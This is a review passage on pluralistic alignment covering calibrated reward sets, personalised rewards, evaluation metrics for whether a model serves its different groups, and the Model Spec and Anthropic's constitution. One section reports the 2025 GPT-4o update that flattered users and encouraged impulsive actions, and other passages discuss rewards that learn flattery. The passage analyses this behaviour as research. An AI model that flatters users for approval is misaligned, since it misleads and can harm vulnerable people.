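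The demonstration used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who differed in how much they valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The fitted rewards ordered pairs of responses correctly 86–91% of the time. When all 30 jurors came from one century, four voting rules chose the same winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed in only one of three cases, so the choice of rule seems to matter more when jurors disagree. Freedman wrote the populations and the six components by hand, so the demonstration tests the method on invented data and doesn't show whether it can follow real moral change.

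Freedman also proved that if values move by at most $\delta$ between rounds of recruitment and the jury keeps people from the last $\omega$ rounds, outdated jurors add at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the error. A smaller $\omega$ keeps the jury more current but leaves fewer jurors to represent everyone. Changing $\omega$ doesn't help if people start to care about something that the fixed components can't express.

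### Anonymous comparisons and pairwise calibration

Without groups or identifiers, a developer can still train several rewards that reproduce the amount of disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls a set of rewards pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of rewards that prefer one matches the share of annotators who do:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

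Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward $r_j$, and the bracket is 1 when $r_j$ is higher for $y_1$. For the college crowd with decisive choices, two rewards that rank the responses ABC and CBA, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, are perfectly calibrated. So are three rewards that rank them ABC, BAC and CAB, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both sets preserve the split on each pair, so calibration can't be used to tell which viewpoints people actually hold.

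Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for a single prompt, but a small set can be close to calibrated. If a developer could draw $k$ annotators at random and use their true rewards, the expected squared error on each pair would be at most $1/(4k)$, so with 25 rewards it would be at most 0.01.

The paper's practical method adds one reward at a time. It trains the first on the annotators' vote shares, finds where the current set over- or underestimates support for a response, and trains the next reward to correct those errors. If 80% of annotators prefer A to C and the first reward also prefers A, the set predicts 100% support for A, which is 20 percentage points too high. This error pushes the next reward towards C. After each addition, the method recalculates all the weights.

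In tests with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, two to four rewards matched the vote shares better than any single reward that always sides with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six rewards. This comparison favours using several rewards, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward also predicts vote shares from the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. A better reason to use several rewards is that each can train its own policy, whereas a single reward leads to a policy that favours the majority's choice.

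With calibration, mistakes also count as viewpoints. If everyone prefers response A to response C but picks C by mistake 10% of the time, a calibrated set of rewards must give 10% of its weight to rewards that prefer C.

The paper proposes removing outliers, meaning rewards that disagree with people much more often than the best single reward does, and proves that this needn't ruin calibration. But a strict threshold could remove a real minority. In the college crowd, the ABC reward disagrees with 20% of people and the CBA reward with 80%. A rule that removed any reward whose disagreement rate was more than three times the lowest would remove the CBA reward, which represents the poorer students.

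How the developer uses the set matters as much as how well it fits. If students can choose between the policies, richer students get A, poorer students get C, and average utility reaches 0.84. If the chatbot instead picks a policy at random in proportion to its weight, as random dictatorship would, the average is 0.63, slightly worse than always writing A. The paper also suggests showing several responses together or merging them into one.

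### The case for personal rewards

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. Someone with minority preferences on formality, detail and tone gets a model that doesn't match any of them. In Gârbacea's view, personalisation helps such people without making anyone else worse off.

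The college example supports this when identification is perfect, since both groups prefer their own response to B. But the claim depends on accurate identification, because richer students lose out once errors exceed one in six. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. However, LaMP mostly tests whether a model can reproduce what a user wrote or chose, not whether the user prefers the result. In PRISM-X, where people judged the models, personal tuning brought only a small gain.

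One objection to personal rewards is that most people provide too little data. Gârbacea replies that these rewards can build on what a model has learned from others. According to Freedman, Shenfeld and colleagues found that ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights on shared components. This reply is convincing for people who resemble somebody in the data, but least convincing for people with unusual needs, who also have the most to gain. Serving many small adaptations of one model is also practical, since existing software can run thousands on a single GPU.

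**Stereotyping** is a danger when a system guesses preferences from traits. The pairwise calibration paper notes that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that models told to adopt a group's viewpoint often produce stereotyped answers. Learning from a person's own choices avoids much of this problem, and Gârbacea also proposes letting users inspect and correct what the system has inferred. But any method that has only a few choices to learn from falls back on what similar people wanted, so the chatbot could still mistake a poorer student for a richer one because she asks about campus life first.

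The privacy objection applies even to harmless-looking data, because, as Gârbacea points out, preferences about style and content can reveal a person's politics, health or finances. A college chatbot's personal weights, for example, would be a rough record of family income. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data, letting people delete it, and using techniques such as differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution. These measures can stop the shared model from exposing someone, but a personal profile has to describe its owner to be useful, so whoever holds it can still misuse it.

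A reward learned from one person's approval may also train a model to flatter them. If a student rates responses higher when they praise her essay, her ratings don't show whether she values praise or a correct assessment. Gârbacea discusses the related risks that personalised models will repeat people's existing beliefs or gradually steer what they want. One reply is that many people also want a model to challenge them, and that developers can require exposure to different viewpoints. Gârbacea adds that pooled training also affects opinion, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. That is a fair criticism of pooling, but it doesn't show that personal rewards resist flattery. Pooling gives some protection against flattery, but only when people want to hear opposite things, because praise that nearly everyone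 enjoys will still be rated highly.

Finally, a user's reward may leave out **harm to other people**, who provide no ratings, and better personalisation makes this problem worse. Gârbacea argues that some behaviour must stay the same whatever a user prefers.

### Limits that every model shares

Gârbacea's proposal, bounded personalisation, divides a model's behaviour into three categories:

| Treatment | Examples |
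|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format, language, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or emotional topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to third parties |

The safeguards include telling users how the system adapts and letting them override it. The division works well for clear cases but not for the college chatbot. Response A contains nothing false, so leaving out the Pell Grant might be a harmless choice of emphasis, but it might also withhold something a student needs to know.

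A developer could resolve this by setting a minimum standard, such as always mentioning financial aid. Richer students would then get B and poorer students C, for an average utility of 0.80. This keeps nearly three-quarters of the gain from full personalisation. It also limits the harm from errors, since a poorer student whom the chatbot mistakes for a richer one gets 0.45 instead of 0.

Shared limits can take several technical forms. One is to give every personal reward a common component for safety and accuracy, but a strong enough personal preference could outweigh it. Another is a separate limit on harm, as in Safe RLHF. That limit would have to apply to each user, because average harm across all users could be low even if a few models were very harmful. GLHF keeps every lottery within a fixed KL distance of a common starting point, which limits how much the responses can differ but doesn't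 determine which differences are acceptable. Brodkey and colleagues also mention work by Latham and Moharrami that sets a minimum level of welfare for protected groups while optimising for the population as a whole.

Someone still has to set the limits. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation with a right to challenge the outcome, much as legal systems set common rules for people with different values. Freedman's jury could make some of these decisions, with its members and voting rule open to inspection. Either way, people must agree on how to combine their preferences about the limits, even if they no longer need to agree on tone or length.

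## Checking whom the trained model serves

After choosing a rule and training a model, a developer still has to find out whom the model serves. Average utility isn't enough to determine this, since it can hide large losses for a small group. Before measuring anything, the developer has to decide what the model should do when people disagree.

### Three targets for one model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of views a society treats as acceptable.) Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a particular perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a target population would.

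Under the first target, the college chatbot would describe campus life and explain financial aid in the same response. Under the second, it would write C for a student who says money is tight. Under the third, it would write A 80% of the time and C 20%, as random dictatorship does. Matching a distribution makes more sense for a model that simulates a survey.

Training on one pooled reward makes the third target harder to reach, because the policy exaggerates the majority's lead. It may interfere less with the first. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF could push models towards covering several views if users prefer such answers, though they want more research. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar argument, that long answers already tend to include a few perspectives.

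### What evidence each target needs

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and sets out what a developer would have to show for each target.

For a range of views, they use two measures. If $O_H$ is the set of positions that people actually support and $O_M$ is the set that the model presents, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

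Suppose people support four positions on a question and the model gives five, three of which match. Its coverage is 75% (three of the four positions people support) and its validity is 60% (three of the five it gave). A model that listed 20 positions could cover all four, but its validity would then be only 20%. The developer also has to merge paraphrases, so that one view in three wordings doesn't count three times, and record who proposed the positions and who judged them reasonable.

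A model that follows a stated perspective has to move towards the people who hold it, and not merely change its answer. Wu and Bodhwani measure this as

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

where $P_H^g$ is how group $g$ answers, $P_0$ is how the model answers without being told about the group, $P_g$ is how it answers when told, and $D$ is a distance between distributions. Suppose 70% of poorer students would choose a cheaper college over a famous one. The model picks the cheaper college 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when the prompt mentions a low income. It moved in the right direction, but the error grew from 20 points to 25, so $\Delta_g$ is negative. The model has learned a caricature. Questions on which the groups agree are a good check for this, because the model's answers should then hardly change.

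A model can give correct answers without deciding the way the organisation it serves would want. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied models that make decisions for organisations and found that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's policy. Such models might give different answers in cases the test didn't include.

To test whether a model's answers match the distribution of answers in a population, researchers often use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend reporting missing answers separately.

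The results can also depend on how a developer elicits the model's answers. The probabilities the model assigns to each option, how often it chooses each option over many samples, and the percentages it gives when asked can all differ.

### Where the research is thin

Wu and Bodhwani sorted the 70 works by target and by whose judgments defined success. Only 29 both stated a target and tested against an identifiable set of real people. Some of these appear more than once in the table because they tested several things.

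| Target | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated perspective | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distribution of answers | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The clearest gap is in the first row, where no work that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria tested whether a model covers the views that a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable. A response could include every position common nationally but omit one that most poorer students hold. They propose a benchmark that would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and record which positions each group finds defensible. A model would get no credit for a position that merely sounds like what a group might think.

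The counts come from one search with strict criteria, so an empty cell doesn't prove that nobody has studied the problem. Many of the other 41 works are from neighbouring fields and had different aims.

### Errors that cancel

A model can match a population as a whole perfectly and still be wrong about every person in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size choose between options A and B (not the chatbot's responses). The last row of the table adds a second model, which doesn't distinguish between the groups.

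| Share choosing A | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model that reverses the groups | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Model that ignores the groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The reversed model's distance from the first group is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8-0.2| + |0.2-0.8|\big) = 0.6$$

and its distance from the second group is the same, but its distance from the total is zero. The model that ignores the groups also matches the total exactly, although it is wrong by 0.3 on each.

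Wu and Bodhwani present the reversal as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed. A less extreme version seems more likely when one group is small. With an 80:20 split, an error of 0.15 on the larger group can cancel an error of 0.6 on the smaller one. Even if nothing cancels, a model that is right about the larger group and reverses the smaller group's preferences misses the total by only 0.12.

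### A checking procedure

A developer can catch most of these problems with five steps:

1. State the target and the reference population, including how and when you recruited the people who represent it.
2. Report results for every group and for the worst-served group, as well as the average.
3. Give the number of people behind each figure and an interval around it.
4. Run the same test on a model trained with a single pooled reward.
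5. If an AI judge scores the responses, compare its judgments with those of people in each group.

Developers can average a model's results in more than one way. Averaging over all judgments gives the most weight to whoever supplied the most data, while averaging over groups gives a group of 20 people the same weight as one of 2,000. Wu and Bodhwani think the choice of average should depend on whom the developer claims the model serves, so a developer who says it serves the public should weight groups by their share of the public.

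Survey estimates are less precise for small groups. Suppose a developer surveys 80 richer and 20 poorer students who use the college chatbot, and 60% of each group are satisfied. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 70% for the richer students and from 39% to 78% for the poorer ones, so the survey couldn't rule out a large gap between them. Asking the same 20 students about more responses helps less than recruiting more students, because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

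The worst-group figure also tends to be too low when groups are small. If a developer tests ten groups of 20 people and exactly 60% of every group would be satisfied, the lowest of the ten results will still be around 43% on average. It's worth retesting the lowest-scoring group with new people before redesigning anything. Wu and Bodhwani also mention partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall result. This steadies the estimates but can hide a group that really is different, so the developer should state the assumption that the groups are similar.

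Comparing the model with a single-reward baseline shows whether separate rewards were worth the extra work. The baseline should use the same starting model, preference data and amount of training, and differ only in pooling everyone's preferences into one reward. PRISM-X made this kind of comparison with real users. The test should also include the starting model, because training can leave some groups worse off, as Nash learning did in Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment.

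An AI judge that is accurate on average can still be useless for a minority. A judge that always prefers response A to response C agrees with 80% of the college chatbot's customers but with none of the poorer ones. The natural standard for a judge's accuracy on a group is how often two members of that group agree with each other. If two poorer students agree 82% of the time, a judge that agrees with them 80% of the time predicts their preferences nearly as well as another poorer student would. Wu and Bodhwani recommend particular care with perspectives that the judge may not represent well. As with reward models, the final test needs a judge that didn't supply the training signal.

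### When the feedback itself is wrong

All of this assumes that people's judgments reflect what they want. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, showed what can happen when they don't. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

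The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked useful alone, but together they may have made the model too agreeable. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

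Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage of testing, so it decided to trust the positive results and release the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The failure that OpenAI describes could happen even if everyone were identical, so it differs from cases where pooling preferences fails a minority. If everyone gave a thumbs-up to praise that they would regret relying on, training on those ratings would produce a model that flatters people. A separate reward for each person wouldn't help. In the college example, by contrast, each student's choices are a good guide to what that student wants, and the harm comes from combining them.

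The weighting of objectives played a part in OpenAI's account. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 2 points higher on user ratings. If ratings have 10% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.7. If they have 40%, the agreeable answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't given its real weights in these accounts, but any weighted sum can change its ranking this way. The change comes from the balance between criteria and can happen even when people don't disagree.

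Combining results across users may also have hidden harm to a minority of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance, and people in a crisis are probably a small share of users. Its user tests relied on aggregate ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which could look good even if those people did badly. OpenAI's accounts don't break the results down by type of user, so it isn't clear from them whether this happened.

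Reporting results by group wouldn't have revealed the flattery if every group had liked it. So a developer also needs a measure that doesn't depend on immediate approval, such as whether people still think the advice was good a month later. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and add tests for sycophancy.

### Similar answers from different models

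If training on pooled preferences favours the majority's answer, models from different companies might all end up giving it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that different models' answers were strikingly similar. The researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described the answers as forming two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

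In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and also examined answers the original team had collected from 43 open-weight models. They confirmed that the answers were concentrated but did not confirm that there were two clusters. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the older ones, and in the new set a sculptor and a pickpocket were both more common than the weaver. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

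Their more important objection concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to different prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed the main threshold for being very similar. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

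Neither study measured how much people's answers vary. "Time is a river" is a familiar metaphor, and 100 people might often give it too. Without that comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. The evidence is better for questions about values, because Zhang and colleagues surveyed people and found that their preferences varied much more than the models' answers.

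None of this shows that reward training is the cause, because the metaphors came from finished models that have other things in common, including much of their training text. Reward training is still a plausible contributor, since the theory predicts that training with a weak KL penalty will narrow a model's answers. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to give the same prompts to one model before and after reward training, and ideally to people as well.

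The remedy depends on whether the models can still produce the alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that the models can. This helps users who know to ask for variety more than it helps everyone else, and the more varied answers don't necessarily reflect views that anybody holds.

### What developers let users change

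OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. These documents now determine much of what a user gets by default, so they matter as much as any voting rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company's document, the Model Spec, divides guidance into levels.

| Guidance | Example | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
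| Hard rules | Refusing to help make a bomb | Users and developers can't change it |
| User-level defaults | Truthfulness, objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guidelines | Tone, style | Signs of what the user prefers |

This resembles Gârbacea's bounded personalisation, except that Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy the same for everyone, while OpenAI lets a user explicitly ask for a different factual stance.

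On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the document and reorganised its guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style and that the model's style should now adapt to each person. Users can still ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it, a risk the GPT-4o episode showed.

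The revision also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. If the college chatbot did this, it could again mistake a poorer student for a richer one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. One hard case is whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant to a student who asked only about campus life.

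With a published standard, people can tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a policy. But OpenAI says the document describes the behaviour it wants, not how it trains models to behave that way, so outsiders can't learn from it how the company combines annotators' judgments. OpenAI also released tests of how well its models follow the document, but a model could pass them all and still serve some people badly if the defaults don't suit those people. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the new version.

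### How much say the public has

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the most detailed account of public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people tend to disagree. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

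The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training. An average also can't show whether everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of the people disagreed with nearly all of them. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can look for such a group.

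OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The exercise was therefore a consultation, and OpenAI kept the final decision. One reason for this is that people who judge one response at a time don't see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. According to Constantin, OpenAI asked the public again in October 2026 what people disagreed with in the Spec.

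Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the constitution directly shapes the behaviour of its model, Claude. Many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models, according to *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic has also asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they want from AI. The foreword to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) uses their answers to illustrate the benefits of AI, which is different from letting users decide how Claude behaves by default.

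OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that later work could define several defaults, each reflecting different values. OpenAI would then have to decide who gets which default, or let people choose.
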